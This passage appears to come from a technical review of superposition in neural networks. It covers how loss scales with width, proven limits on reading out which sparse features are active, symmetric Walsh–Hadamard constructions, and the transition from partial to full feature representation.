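$$\sum_{i>m} i^{-\alpha}\approx\frac{m^{-(\alpha-1)}}{\alpha-1}\qquad(\alpha>1,\ n\gg m).$$

So the loss follows a power law only if the feature frequencies do, in which case its exponent is $\alpha-1$. The trained networks closest to this ideal had exponents near that value.

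In the strong regime the exponent depended much less on the frequencies. With 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024, Liu and colleagues measured exponents of $1.01\pm0.05$ for exponentially decaying frequencies, $1.0\pm0.1$ for a power law and $0.89\pm0.05$ for a linear decline. Their explanation is that interference adds squared overlaps of order $1/m$ to the loss.

That argument depends on the bias. When one feature is active with strength $v$, its squared interference on all the other outputs totals about $nv^2/m$, and the ReLU alone removes half of it. For $n=1000$ and $m=50$ this leaves $10v^2$, ten times the squared error from ignoring the feature. A negative bias of a few times $1/\sqrt m$ removes most of the interference, but it also lowers the active feature's output by that amount, which again gives a squared error of order $1/m$. Liu and colleagues assume a bias of about this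 size without solving for the best one. Guo and colleagues optimise the scale and bias within the Gaussian model and also get a loss that falls as $1/m$ when every feature has a vector.

Liu and colleagues found that, at a fixed degree of superposition, the loss was roughly proportional to the number of active features $k$, for $k$ between 1 and about 7.5. Guo and colleagues observed approximately quadratic growth in wide networks. The Gaussian model also suggests $k^2$, because each of the $k$ active features has noise with variance proportional to $k/m$. The model is probably a poor guide to Liu and colleagues' experiment, which had so few active features.

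In the strong regime, about $m^2/2$ of the most common features had vectors longer than 1, and their mean squared overlap matched the Welch value. This match is weak evidence that training structured the vectors, because that many random vectors would have almost the same mean squared overlap. The sizes of the overlaps usually varied less than they do among random vectors, especially when the features had similar frequencies, which is better evidence of learned structure.

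For very unequal frequencies the exponent rose above 1, and Liu and colleagues summarise their measurements with the rule $\max\{1,\,2(\alpha-1)\}$. The second expression comes from assuming that the features beyond the first $m^2/2$ crowd together and dominate the loss. But if the loss is a sum of two power laws with fixed coefficients, the one with the smaller exponent dominates at large widths, so one would expect a minimum instead of a maximum. Liu and colleagues suggest that training selects the faster decay, but they present the rule as an observation and don't predict where the switch occurs. In further runs with $m^2/2$ larger than $n$, the exponent stayed near 1 for $\alpha$ below 1.5, and above 1.5 it rose more slowly than the rule predicts.

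### The measurements in language models

To compare the theory with real models, Liu and colleagues treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature. Its vector is the corresponding row of the output matrix, which turns the final hidden state into a score for every token. They examined open models from the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia families, with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Every token had a nonzero vector, which they took as a sign of strong superposition, and token frequencies followed a power law with $\alpha$ close to 1. The mean squared overlap between normalised rows fell roughly as $1/m$, but the data were too noisy to fit a line.

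They then measured each model's loss on four text datasets and fitted

$$L=\frac{C}{m^{a}}+L_0,$$

with a common $C$ and $a$ and a separate $L_0$ for each combination of family and dataset, 18 parameters in all. The exponent came out at $a=0.91\pm0.04$. For the Chinchilla models, which DeepMind trained to study scaling, they combined a published exponent with a fit of their own. The published result is that loss falls with the number of parameters $N$ with exponent $0.35\pm0.02$. Their fit to the sizes of the Chinchilla models has $N$ growing as $m^{2.52\pm0.03}$, and together these give $a=0.88\pm0.06$. Both values are close to 1, though each is about two standard errors below it.

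The overlaps are weak evidence for the theory, because random rows would also have squared overlaps of $1/m$. The loss exponents are more informative, but wider language models are also deeper and have more parameters, so any mechanism that makes the loss fall as about $N^{-0.36}$ would produce the same dependence on width. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the transformer layers must also contribute a loss, whose form is unknown to them. They argue that well-proportioned models balance it against the representation loss, so that both fall at a similar rate. It's also unclear whether tokens are the right features, since a language model may represent many concepts that don't correspond to single tokens. Training a series of models that differ only in width would test the $1/m$ prediction more directly than comparing published models, which also differ in depth.

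## Proven limits on reading out which features are active

The Gaussian model of interference is least reliable in the tail, where a threshold readout makes its errors. Ivanitskiy and colleagues don't use this model in their theorems on support recovery. Support recovery requires each output of the ReLU network to be positive if its feature is active and zero if it is not. They restrict features to 0 or 1 because a very weak activation would be lost in the interference. One theorem covers random inputs and allows a small chance of failure, while the others cover every input with at most $k$ active features.

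### Typical inputs

Suppose each feature is active independently with probability $p$. Let $\alpha$ be the smallest squared length of any direction, $\mu$ the largest overlap in absolute value (the coherence), and $\lambda_{\max}$ the largest eigenvalue of the frame operator $WW^\top$. Theorem 1 uses the bias

$$b_i=-\tfrac12\|w_i\|^2-p\sum_{j\neq i}w_i\cdot w_j .$$

With this bias the network finds exactly the right set of active features with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, provided that

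$$p\le\frac1{\lambda_{\max}}\left(\frac{\alpha}{8\log(2n/\varepsilon)}-\frac{\mu}{6}\right),$$

where the logarithm is natural.

The proof starts by writing output $i$ before the ReLU as

$$\|w_i\|^2\big(x_i-\tfrac12\big)+\sum_{j\neq i}(w_i\cdot w_j)(x_j-p).$$

The first part is $\|w_i\|^2/2$ if the feature is active and $-\|w_i\|^2/2$ if it is not. The second part is the interference, shifted by the bias so that its average is zero. The output is therefore correct whenever the centred interference is smaller in size than $\|w_i\|^2/2$.

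The terms of the interference are independent, none exceeds $\mu$ in size, and their variances add up to at most $p\lambda_{\max}\|w_i\|^2$. Bernstein's inequality, which bounds the tail of such a sum, gives

$$\Pr\big(|\text{interference}|\ge t\big)\le 2\exp\left(-\frac{t^2/2}{p\lambda_{\max}\|w_i\|^2+\mu t/3}\right).$$

We take $t=\|w_i\|^2/2$. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of the $n$ outputs is wrong is at most the sum of their individual chances of being wrong, so it is enough for each chance to be at most $\varepsilon/n$. Solving for $p$ gives the condition in the theorem.

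In a tight frame of unit vectors, $\lambda_{\max}=n/m$, and the condition becomes

$$k\le m\left(\frac1{8\log(2n/\varepsilon)}-\frac\mu6\right).$$

The network recovers typical inputs if the coherence is well below $1/\log n$ and $k$ is well below $m/\log n$. The constant 8 also appeared in the Gaussian estimate for a threshold of one half. The extra term, $\mu/6$, comes from the part of Bernstein's inequality that allows for tails heavier than Gaussian.

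A tight frame with high coherence can do much worse. One example is $2m$ features arranged in $m$ perpendicular opposite pairs, which gives the lowest squared error for very sparse data. Its coherence is 1, so Theorem 1 gives no guarantee. Recovery fails whenever both members of a pair are active, because they cancel. The expected number of such pairs is $mp^2=k^2/(4m)$, so keeping the failure rate below 1 per cent requires $k$ to be at most about $0.2\sqrt m$.

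Another version of Theorem 1 bounds the error in the output values. With unit vectors and doubled outputs, replacing the bracket with $\delta^2/(8\log(2n/\varepsilon))-\delta\mu/6$ guarantees that every output is within $\delta$ of its true value. When coherence is small, halving the permitted error therefore cuts the guaranteed number of active features to about a quarter.

### Every input with at most k active features

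For a guarantee without exceptions, the bias has to work against the worst possible companions of each feature. Suppose feature $i$ is inactive. The largest false signal that $k$ active features can send it is the sum of its $k$ largest positive overlaps, which we can call $P_i(k)$. If feature $i$ is active, the other $k-1$ active features can lower its score by at most $N_i(k-1)$, the total size of its $k-1$ most negative overlaps. A suitable bias exists exactly when

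$$P_i(k)+N_i(k-1)<\|w_i\|^2\qquad\text{for every } i.$$

This criterion, Lemma 4, is exact. If the inequality holds, setting $b_i=-P_i(k)$ works. If it fails for some feature, that feature's highest score when inactive is at least as large as its lowest score when active, so no threshold can separate the two cases.

The three arrows at 120 degrees have no positive overlaps. The sum is $1/2$ with two active features and 1 with three, so the limit is two active features. In the regular pentagon, the sum with two active features is already $0.62+0.81=1.43$, so the limit is one. Opposite pairs also have a limit of one, in any number of dimensions.

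One can check the criterion for any given $W$ by sorting each row of the Gram matrix. The corresponding condition in compressed sensing, the null space property, is hard to verify for a given matrix.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues also give a simpler number that ignores the signs of the overlaps. A matrix is strictly diagonally dominant if each diagonal entry is larger in absolute value than the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Let $k'$ be the largest number such that every choice of $k'$ features has a strictly diagonally dominant Gram matrix. If $k_{\max}$ is the exact worst-case limit, then

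$$\left\lfloor\frac{k'}2\right\rfloor\le k_{\max}\le k' .$$

The lower bound holds because the criterion adds up at most $2k-1$ overlaps, and diagonal dominance for $2k$ features bounds the sum of any $2k-1$ of them. The upper bound holds because the $k-1$ largest overlaps in absolute value never add up to more than the criterion's sum. The triangle and the pentagon both have $k'=2$, and their limits, 2 and 1 respectively, are the two ends of the range.

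If the entries of $W$ are independent standard normal numbers and $n\ge m\ge100$, then with probability at least 90 per cent

$$\left\lfloor\frac12\sqrt{\frac{m}{\log(40n^2)}}\right\rfloor\le k'\le\left\lceil\frac32\sqrt{5m}\right\rceil .$$

The bounds are far apart in practice, at 6 and 215 for $m=4096$ and $n=65{,}536$. The lower one depends on $n$ more realistically, because adding features increases the worst-case overlap between a given feature and the others active with it.

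Equiangular tight frames, whose overlaps all have the size given by the Welch bound, avoid this loss. The $k-1$ largest overlaps add up to $(k-1)\mu$, so

$$k'=\left\lceil\frac1\mu\right\rceil=\left\lceil\sqrt{\frac{m(n-1)}{n-m}}\,\right\rceil .$$

Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that the limit is exactly $\lfloor k'/2\rfloor$ for real frames with $n>m+1$. When $n$ is much larger than $m$, the limit is about $\sqrt m/2$.

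The hard part of the proof is showing that some feature has enough overlaps of both signs to reach the lower end of the range. Reversing a direction changes the signs of its overlaps but not their sizes. In any equiangular tight frame, reversing some of the directions can make all of a chosen feature's overlaps positive, and every other feature then has the same known number of negative overlaps. If two features had very unbalanced signs before the reversals, the count would differ from this known number, so at most one feature can be very unbalanced. The remaining small cases, such as the six icosahedral directions, need a separate check.

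The regular simplex is an exception, but it stores only one more feature than there are dimensions ($n=m+1$). All its overlaps are negative, and the limit is $m$ active features, twice what the rule for larger frames would give.

### Two frames in numbers

The paper illustrates recovery with a frame of 50 vectors in 25 dimensions, in which any two vectors overlap by $\pm1/7$. Here $k'=7$ and the worst-case limit is three active features. With three active, an inactive feature scores at most $3/7$ and an active one at least $5/7$. With four, an active and an inactive feature can both score $4/7$, so no threshold separates them for every input.

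Yet the input in the illustration has six active features, and the network recovers them with a threshold of $6/7$. With six active features, an inactive feature can never score above $6/7$, so the only possible error is missing an active one. An active feature passes the threshold if at least three of its five overlaps with the other active features are positive, and all six features in this input meet that condition.

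Most inputs with six active features do not pass. The directions in this frame sum to zero, so each feature has 21 positive and 28 negative overlaps. If the signs were independent with these frequencies, only about one input in fifty would pass. By the same estimate, lower thresholds succeed on more of these inputs but still fail on most. The illustration therefore shows that recovery is possible beyond the worst-case limit, but not that it is typical there. Theorem 1 doesn't help at this size either, because its condition rules out every positive $p$ unless one accepts a failure rate above 52 per cent.

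Now take a much larger frame, with $m=4096$, $n=65{,}536$ and a permitted failure rate of 1 per cent. The Welch value for the coherence is 0.01513, and $\log(2n/\varepsilon)$ is 16.39. Theorem 1 gives

$$k\le4096\,(0.00763-0.00252)\approx20.9 .$$

For the worst case, $1/\mu$ is 66.1, so $k'=67$ and the limit is 33. The guarantee for every input is therefore larger than the guarantee for typical inputs, even though $m/\log n$ grows faster than $\sqrt m$, because the constants matter more than the order of growth at this size.

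However, 20.9 is an average number of active features, whereas 33 is a maximum. The number varies from input to input, and for 99 per cent of random inputs to have at most 33 active features, the average can be no more than about 21.9. On that basis the guarantees are nearly equal. The table repeats the comparison at other widths, still with 16 features per dimension.

| Width | Theorem 1: average active | Worst case: maximum active | Average that keeps 99% of inputs within the maximum |
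|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 3.4 | 17 | 9.6 |
| 4,096 | 20.9 | 33 | 21.9 |
| 16,384 | 94.6 | 66 | 49.4 |

These frames are hypothetical, because a real equiangular tight frame with $n>m+1$ and $n\neq2m$ exists only if $1/\mu$ is an odd integer, and it isn't for any of the three shapes. Both guarantees are conservative for random inputs at width 4,096. With a threshold of one half, the Gaussian model gives an average of about 40 for the same failure rate.

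### Could other weights or decoders do better?

The theorem for equiangular frames doesn't rule out another arrangement with a limit far above $\sqrt m$. Shi and colleagues similarly note that the Welch bound limits coherence-based proofs to about $\sqrt m$, but doesn't show that recovery itself must fail beyond that.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, answer the question for linear readouts. They allow any encoding matrix and any separate decoding matrix, and require every output to be within a fixed error of the truth for every input with at most $k$ active features and values between $-1$ and 1. A width of order $k^2\log n$ is enough. They also prove that the width must be at least of order

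$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac nk ,$$

provided $n$ is large enough compared with $k^3$. This condition excludes the simplex. The bound extends to binary features that the decoder only has to classify, and a bias and an activation function don't help much. So the square root in the worst-case limit is a property of one-step readouts in general, apart from logarithmic factors.

Their proof uses the $n \times n$ matrix of inner products between the readout directions and the feature directions, which has rank at most $m$ and diagonal entries close to 1. If $m$ is too small, any large group of features must contain a pair whose crosstalk exceeds the permitted error divided by $k$. Turán's theorem from graph theory then implies that there are enough such pairs for some readout to have crosstalk this large from at least $2k$ features. At least $k$ of these contributions have the same sign, so activating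 those $k$ features together pushes the output past the permitted error.

In compressed sensing, a decoder that searches for the sparsest input consistent with the hidden vector can recover every input with $k$ active features exactly when the width is of order $k\log(n/k)$. The hidden layer can therefore hold information about far more active features than a single matrix multiplication and threshold can extract in the worst case.

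### Graded activations, correlated features and trained weights

The theorems of Ivanitskiy and colleagues apply only to features that are 0 or 1. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, allows graded activations of size at most 1. The set of active features is fixed and the unit directions are random. Without noise, all $n$ estimates are within $\eta$ of the truth with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ if

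$$m\ge\frac{2k}{\eta^2}\log\frac{2n}\varepsilon .$$

For binary features, an error of one half is tolerable, so the constant is 8 again. In the example with $m=4096$, this guarantees recovery of 31 active features.

Identifying which graded features are active requires a known minimum strength $s$ for active features. The error must stay below $s/2$, so the required width grows as $1/s^2$. If active features can be as weak as 0.1, the width must be a hundred times as large as for binary features. In the original toy model, strengths have no positive minimum, so this argument doesn't guarantee exact recovery of the set of active features at any width.

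Theorem 1 also doesn't cover correlated features, because its proof uses Bernstein's inequality, which needs independent terms. If features fire in groups of five, the proof can treat each group as one term, but the bound on the variance becomes five times as large and the guaranteed $k$ falls by at least that factor. The worst-case theorems still apply to correlated features, since they cover every combination of active features. Vompa's result also allows any pattern of co-activation, as long as the directions are independent of it. Training breaks that condition, because a trained network's directions depend on which features occur together. The failure probability is also an average over random sets of directions, so an individual set can do worse.

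None of these theorems shows that training finds suitable weights. Ivanitskiy and colleagues note that their constructions resemble trained toy models, whose feature vectors tend to have nearly equal lengths and small overlaps, and whose biases tend to be small and negative. But a trained network's largest overlaps may still be too large, and a few large overlaps are enough to lower the worst-case limit.

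Borobia and colleagues measured a related limit in trained weights, the number of active features at which some feature is certain to be unreadable by any linear readout with a bias. All 40 published weight matrices they examined reached this limit between 4 and 40 active features earlier than random directions of the same shape. In their small networks, training on squared error reduced the limit to 1. Training on the fourth power of the error gave limits that rose from about 4.5 to 10.5 as the networks widened to 400 dimensions, but the advantage over untrained networks shrank from 42 per cent to 18 per cent at the largest width.

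## Very many interchangeable features, solved by symmetry

Cowsik and colleagues study how well a trained network reconstructs its inputs, and how close it comes to the best possible reconstruction, when all features have the same firing probability and importance, in the limit of very large $n$. The recovery theorems don't cover this because they only show what some choice of weights can do.

Their compressing and decompressing matrices can differ, so the product of the two, an $n$ by $n$ matrix $M$ of rank at most $m$, replaces the Gram matrix. Row $i$ of $M$ holds each input's weight in output $i$ before the bias and the ReLU.

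### What large trained networks have in common

Cowsik and colleagues trained networks at many combinations of $p$ and $m/n$, with $n$ between 128 and 8192. They stopped training when the average loss over 100 batches was no lower than over the previous 100.

One of these networks had $n=512$ and $p=4.5$ per cent, so about 23 features were active at a time. Its diagonal entries were $1.29\pm0.01$ and its biases $-0.18\pm0.01$. The off-diagonal entries were much smaller, averaged about zero and looked like noise. Each output therefore multiplies its own feature by the same factor, subtracts the same amount and adds a random-looking mixture of the other features. The factor is above 1 to offset the negative bias, as in the trained pentagons.

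Cowsik and colleagues tested whether this holds generally by measuring how much the diagonal entries, the biases and the total squared off-diagonal weight varied from row to row. All three became more uniform as $n$ grew. At $n=128$ the diagonal entries varied most where $p$ and $m/n$ were both small, which they attributed to the small size of the matrix. Guo and colleagues later found that narrow networks break the symmetry even at $n=10{,}000$.

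A further test concerns the shape of the interference. A sum of many independent terms is close to Gaussian if no small group of terms dominates it, and the Lyapunov condition makes this precise. The statistic in the paper is

$$\Lambda=\max_i\frac{\sum_{j\neq i}|M_{ij}|^3}{\big(\sum_{j\neq i}M_{ij}^2\big)^{3/2}} .$$

It equals 1 if a single entry accounts for all the interference in some row, and $1/\sqrt{n-1}$ if all the off-diagonal entries have the same size. In the trained networks it fell toward zero as $n$ grew.

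This statistic depends only on the weights, however, and for a given input only the active features contribute to the sum. The full Lyapunov ratio for sparse inputs is larger by a factor of about $1.3/\sqrt p$. For off-diagonal weights that look like Gaussian noise, it is roughly $2/\sqrt k$. A large $n$ therefore doesn't guarantee a small ratio. At $n=8192$ the ratio is about 0.1 for $p=0.045$ but about 0.7 for $p=0.001$, where only eight features are active on average.

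### Three numbers in place of a matrix

Call the common diagonal entry $a$ and the common bias $b$. Output $i$ is then

$$y_i=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(a(x_i+\nu_i)+b\big),\qquad \nu_i=\frac1a\sum_{j\neq i}M_{ij}x_j .$$

If the interference $\nu_i$ is Gaussian, only its mean and variance matter. The bias can absorb the mean, which leaves the standard deviation $\sigma$. Every feature has the same loss, so we can drop the index and split the loss according to whether the feature is inactive or active with strength $u$:

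$$L=(1-p)\,\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(a\nu+b)^2\big]+p\,\mathbb E\big[(u-\mathrm{ReLU}(a(u+\nu)+b))^2\big].$$

This is the loss per feature. The gain $a$, the bias $b$ and the noise level $\sigma$ replace the $n^2$ entries of $M$ and the $n$ biases.

The interference behaves like noise at any single output, even though the input determines it completely. Output $i$ receives only the sum, without information about which other features are active, so it can't subtract their contributions.

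As before, a negative bias reduces false signals on inactive outputs but distorts the active ones. With less noise, a smaller bias is enough. The parameters $a$ and $b$ are free, but the network's width limits how small $\sigma$ can be.

### The least possible noise

Once $M$ is rescaled so that its diagonal entries are all 1, the Welch bound limits its off-diagonal entries, even if $M$ isn't symmetric. The same bound applies to every linear decoder with unit gain.

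Cowsik and colleagues prove this with the Schur decomposition, which writes $M$ as $QUQ^\dagger$, where $Q$ is unitary (the complex version of a rotation) and $U$ is upper triangular with the eigenvalues on its diagonal. At most $m$ eigenvalues are nonzero, and they add up to the trace of $M$, which is $n$. Multiplying by $Q$ doesn't change the sum of the squared entries, so

$$\sum_{i,j}M_{ij}^2=\sum_{i,j}|U_{ij}|^2\;\ge\;\sum_{a=1}^m|\lambda_a|^2\;\ge\;\frac{n^2}{m},$$

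where the last step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The squared off-diagonal weight in a row therefore averages at least $n/m-1$. Each input coordinate has variance $p/3-p^2/4$, which gives

$$\sigma^2\;\ge\;\frac{4p-3p^2}{12}\left(\frac nm-1\right).$$

Strictly, this limits the average of the noise variance over rows, but in a symmetric solution all rows have the same variance.

The first inequality is an equality only if $U$ is diagonal, and the second only if all $m$ eigenvalues are equal, in which case each is $n/m$. So the matrices that attain the bound are exactly

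$$M=\frac nm\,P,$$

where $P$ is a symmetric projection onto $m$ dimensions whose diagonal entries are all $m/n$. Such an $M$ is the Gram matrix of a tight frame of unit vectors. The decoder that goes with it can simply be the transpose of the encoder, so having a separate decoder doesn't lower the minimum noise.

### Weights built from a Walsh–Hadamard matrix

To test the theory, Cowsik and colleagues built a matrix of this kind without any training. Let $n$ be a power of two, number the features from 0 to $n-1$ and write the numbers in binary. The entry $H_{ij}$ of the Walsh–Hadamard matrix is $+1$ if $i$ and $j$ have an even number of 1s in the same positions, and $-1$ if they have an odd number. Any two rows of $H$ are perpendicular. Choose a set $S$ of $m$ rows and put

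$$M_{ij}=\frac1m\sum_{k\in S}H_{ik}H_{kj}.$$

The direction of feature $j$ is the vector of the $m$ chosen entries in column $j$, divided by $\sqrt m$. Each diagonal entry of $M$ is an average of $(\pm1)^2$, so it equals 1. The rows of $H$ are perpendicular, so $M$ is $n/m$ times a projection.

The paper's formula for $H$ contains a misprint. It should use a bitwise AND of $i$ and $j$ to count shared 1s, but it uses an exclusive or (XOR), which marks the positions where the two numbers differ. The number of differing positions is even exactly when $i$ and $j$ both have an even number of 1s or both have an odd number. With XOR, the sign would therefore be a product $s_is_j$, where $s_i$ is $+1$ if $i$ has an even number of 1s and $-1$ otherwise. $H$ would then have rank one, and every pair of features would overlap by $+1$ or $-1$.

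With AND, $M_{ij}$ depends only on the XOR of $i$ and $j$. Each row of $M$ therefore contains the same $n$ numbers in a different order, so all rows have exactly the same noise variance. The reordering also produces a repeating, fractal pattern that resembles a Persian rug, which gave the paper its title. The paper's example has 256 features, 40 dimensions and a random choice of $S$.

The choice of rows matters when the matrix is small. For $n=4$ and $m=2$, rows 1 and 2 of $H$ are $(+,-,+,-)$ and $(+,+,-,-)$. They give the four features the directions $(1,1)$, $(-1,1)$, $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, up to length, which form two opposite pairs perpendicular to each other. Rows 0 and 1 are $(+,+,+,+)$ and $(+,-,+,-)$. They give features 0 and 2 the same direction, and features 1 and 3 the same direction, so no decoder can distinguish the two features in either pair. Both choices attain the noise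 bound. With a large $m$ and randomly chosen rows, overlaps this large are very unlikely, and the interference approaches Gaussian noise.

Cowsik and colleagues then chose $a$ and $b$ numerically and plotted the artificial network's loss against $m/n$. The curves were essentially the same as those of trained networks. This is good evidence that the three numbers determine the loss, because they are all that the artificial weights share with the trained ones.

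### Is the symmetric solution the best one?

The comparison with trained networks doesn't show that either kind of network is at the true minimum. With two features per dimension ($m=n/2$) and $p=0.045$, minimising the three-number loss gives about 0.0016 per feature, but storing the features in perpendicular opposite pairs gives a lower loss of $p^2/6$ per feature, or about 0.00034. The pairs satisfy all the symmetries except one. Their diagonals, biases and noise variances are equal, but the interference on each feature comes from a single partner and is far from Gaussian.

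Opposite pairs also win in wider networks if the data are sparse. A network with $m$ between $n/2$ and $n$ can form $n-m$ pairs and give every remaining feature its own dimension, at a cost of

$$\frac{p^2}{3}\Big(1-\frac mn\Big)$$

per feature. Gaussian noise at the minimum level leads to a higher loss than this.

In a network of opposite pairs, $\Lambda$ would be 1, but in the trained networks it shrank with $n$ at every width and sparsity tested, so they had evidently not learned the pairs. Perhaps gradient descent settles into a noisier arrangement when $n$ is large. Below $m=n/2$ there are too many features for opposite pairs, and small blocks such as pentagons have a loss of order $p$. The noise-like arrangement has a lower loss in this range if the data are sparse enough but $k$ is still large.

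### From order $p$ to order $p^2$

For small $p$, the minimum noise variance is about $pn/(3m)$ when $m$ is much smaller than $n$. The noise is therefore much larger than the signal if $m/n$ is far below $p$, and much smaller if $m/n$ is far above $p$.

In the narrow case the best gain tends to zero, because amplifying a feature amplifies even more noise. Cowsik and colleagues show that the loss per feature approaches $p/3$, up to a term of order $p^2$. When a positive bias is much larger than the remaining noise, the output is nearly constant. The best constant is $p/2$, which gives a loss of $p/3-p^2/4$, the same as dropping every feature.

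In the wide case, start with a gain of 1 and a bias of $-t\sigma$, and consider how large $t$ should be. Each active output is now too low by $t\sigma$, which adds about $p\,t^2\sigma^2$ to the loss. Each inactive output lets through only the noise above $t\sigma$, and the mean square of what gets through is at most

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}e^{-t^2/2}.$$

Inactive outputs outnumber active ones by about $1/p$ to 1. For their loss to be no larger than order $p\sigma^2$, the exponential has to be about as small as $p$, so

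$$t=\sqrt{2\ln\frac1p}.$$

The inactive outputs then contribute at most about $p\sigma^2/2$, and the distortion of the active ones contributes $2p\sigma^2\ln(1/p)$. A smaller bias would let through too much noise, while a larger one would only add distortion. The loss contains a logarithm because the bias has to suppress the noise in about $1/p$ inactive outputs for each active one.

Substituting the noise variance gives a loss of order $p^2(n/m)\ln(1/p)$. To find the constant, one also has to choose the best gain. With gain $a$, the systematic error on an active feature of strength $u$ is $(a-1)u-t\sigma$. It is smallest on average at $a=1+\tfrac32t\sigma$, where its mean square is $t^2\sigma^2/4$, a quarter of the value at gain 1. The leading term of the loss is then

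$$L\approx\frac{p^2}{6}\,\frac nm\,\ln\frac1p ,$$

which agrees with the constant that Guo and colleagues derived on their scale of activations.

The formula gives only a rough estimate of the bias. At $p=0.005$ it predicts a bias 3.3 noise widths below zero, whereas minimising the small-noise loss numerically gives about 2.4. The resulting losses are still within about 5 per cent of each other, because the formula overstates the loss caused by the bias but leaves out the noise on active features.

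At the same $p$, with one dimension for every ten features, minimising the full three-number loss gives about 0.00026 per feature, compared with 0.0017 for dropping every feature. The ReLU network therefore removes about 84 per cent of the loss, whereas a linear network of the same width removes 10 per cent. The noise level here is 0.12, which is no longer very small, and the leading-order formula gives about 0.00022, roughly a sixth too low.

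Summed over all $n$ features, with $k=pn$, the formula becomes

$$\frac{k^2}{6m}\ln\frac nk .$$

If the number of active features stays fixed, adding more features to the list increases the total loss only logarithmically.

Some nonlinearities work less well. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) replaces the ReLU with an odd power, such as the cube, removes the bias and uses active values that are symmetric around zero. Its theorem covers every $W$ and assumes no symmetry between features. For a power $q$ and more than $m^q$ features, the best network lowers the total loss by at most order $p\,m^q$, relative to a network that always outputs zero. Linear networks and networks with perpendicular directions lower it by only order $pm$.

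The proof uses the fact that the $q$-th power of an inner product is an inner product between vectors with $m^q$ entries. The decoder is therefore a linear readout of $m^q$ numbers, so it can recover at most about $m^q$ features' worth of signal. Some $W$ achieves recovery of this order when $p$ is at most about $m^{-q}$, which means that on average no more than about one of the $m^q$ stored features is active. For denser data, the upper and lower bounds differ. In experiments with $q = 3$, 6,000 features, and 10 or 15 dimensions, the improvement was proportional to $p$ for very sparse data, as predicted, but the results for denser data did not show which bound is closer to the true value.

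### What a better activation function could gain

The ReLU is one way to turn a noisy reading into an estimate. Cowsik and colleagues ask how much any other function of the same reading could improve on the ReLU. Their argument counts only the errors on active features, so it holds even if the decoder knows exactly which features are active.

Suppose an active feature of strength $u$ produces the reading $z=u+\nu$. The estimate with the smallest mean squared error is the average of $u$ given $z$, and its error is the variance of $u$ given $z$. Since $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1, its distribution given $z$ is a Gaussian centred on $z$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, cut off at 0 and 1. If $z$ is at least $\sigma$ away from both ends, at least 68 per cent of this distribution lies within $\sigma$ of $z$. The spread of that part alone gives a variance of at least a constant times $\sigma^2$.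 For $\sigma$ below $1/4$, a fixed share of readings falls in this range, so

$$L\;\ge\;C\,p\,\sigma^2\;\approx\;\frac{C}{3}\,\frac{p^2n}{m}$$

for some positive constant $C$. When $\sigma$ is small, nearly all readings are many noise widths from the ends, and $C$ is close to 1.

Changing the activation function can improve the loss by a factor of $\ln(1/p)$. The paper's proofs allow this, although its abstract concludes that the improvement is at most a constant factor. One function that achieves it outputs zero below a cut-off and passes the reading on unchanged above it. This function can set the inactive outputs to zero without lowering the strong ones, which removes the distortion that produced the logarithm. It does lose active features weaker than the cut-off, but these are few and their squared strengths are small, so for weak noise the loss comes close to the lower bound. At realistic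 sparsities the possible gain over the ReLU is modest, a factor of about 2.8 at $p=0.005$ and 3.4 at $p=0.001$ in the small-noise limit.

Sparse autoencoders typically read features from a language model's activations with one linear map and a simple nonlinearity. Several newer designs change the nonlinearity, for example by adding a separate gate for each feature or by keeping only the $k$ largest outputs. Cowsik and colleagues argue that these changes can improve the detection of active features but don't remove the noise in their strengths. As support, they cite published comparisons in which different designs scaled similarly and differed mainly by a constant factor.

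The lower bound assumes Gaussian noise. Opposite pairs at $m=n/2$ with an ordinary ReLU have a loss of $p^2/6$ per feature. For Gaussian noise of the same variance, the bound is $p^2/3$ when $p$ is small, which is twice as large. In a language model, features are also correlated, and nobody knows how many there are or how often they fire. The argument therefore explains why a better activation function might not help much, but it doesn't quantify the error of a particular sparse autoencoder.

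### Decoding all the features together

The noise bound limits decoders that estimate each feature from its own reading. A decoder that uses the whole hidden vector can do better, because the interference on each feature comes from other features, which it can also estimate. If the $k$ active features are known, the hidden vector provides $m$ linear equations in their $k$ unknown strengths. The decoder can then recover the strengths exactly, as long as the active directions are linearly independent.

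Convex decoding chooses, among all inputs consistent with the hidden vector, the one whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values. Computers can solve this problem efficiently, whereas searching for the sparsest consistent input can take far too long. As Guo and colleagues note from the compressed-sensing literature, convex decoding typically recovers the input exactly for random directions once the width exceeds a threshold of order $k\log(n/k)$. It fails sharply below that threshold. The decoder has to know the compression matrix.

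With $n=8192$ and $p=0.005$, about $k=41$ features are active and $k\log(n/k)$ is about 217. A network with 819 dimensions is well above that threshold, so convex decoding should reconstruct typical inputs exactly, while the ReLU decoder's loss is still about a sixth of the loss from dropping every feature. Cowsik and colleagues therefore suggest that sparse autoencoders need more elaborate decoders when exact feature strengths matter, for instance when researchers want to insert an autoencoder into a language model without disturbing the later layers.

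## The transition from partial to full representation

The symmetric solution assumes that a network treats identical features alike. Guo and colleagues found that this assumption holds only above a certain width. In narrower networks, some features keep a direction and the others lose theirs, although nothing in the data distinguishes them.

### Identical features that split into two groups

The main experiment had $n=10{,}000$ equally important features, with $k=50$ active on average, so $p=0.005$. Guo and colleagues trained networks of many widths for 30,000 steps, with a fresh batch of 10,000 inputs at each step and no penalty on large weights. Every feature started with a random vector of length 1 and a bias of zero.

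In the narrow networks, the feature lengths formed two clusters, one close to zero and the other of order 1. The biases split in the same way. In the wide networks, all features had nearly the same length and bias.

To count the represented features without choosing a cut-off, Guo and colleagues use the participation ratio of the squared lengths:

$$r=\frac{\big(\sum_i\|w_i\|^2\big)^2}{\sum_i\|w_i\|^4}.$$

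If some vectors share one length and the rest are zero, $r$ is the number of nonzero vectors. Very short vectors add little to $r$. For example, with 3,000 vectors of length 1 and 7,000 of length 0.1, $r$ is about 3,140. The order parameter is $r/n$, which equals 1 when all the vectors have the same length. The critical width $m^*$ is the smallest width at which the lengths form a single cluster.

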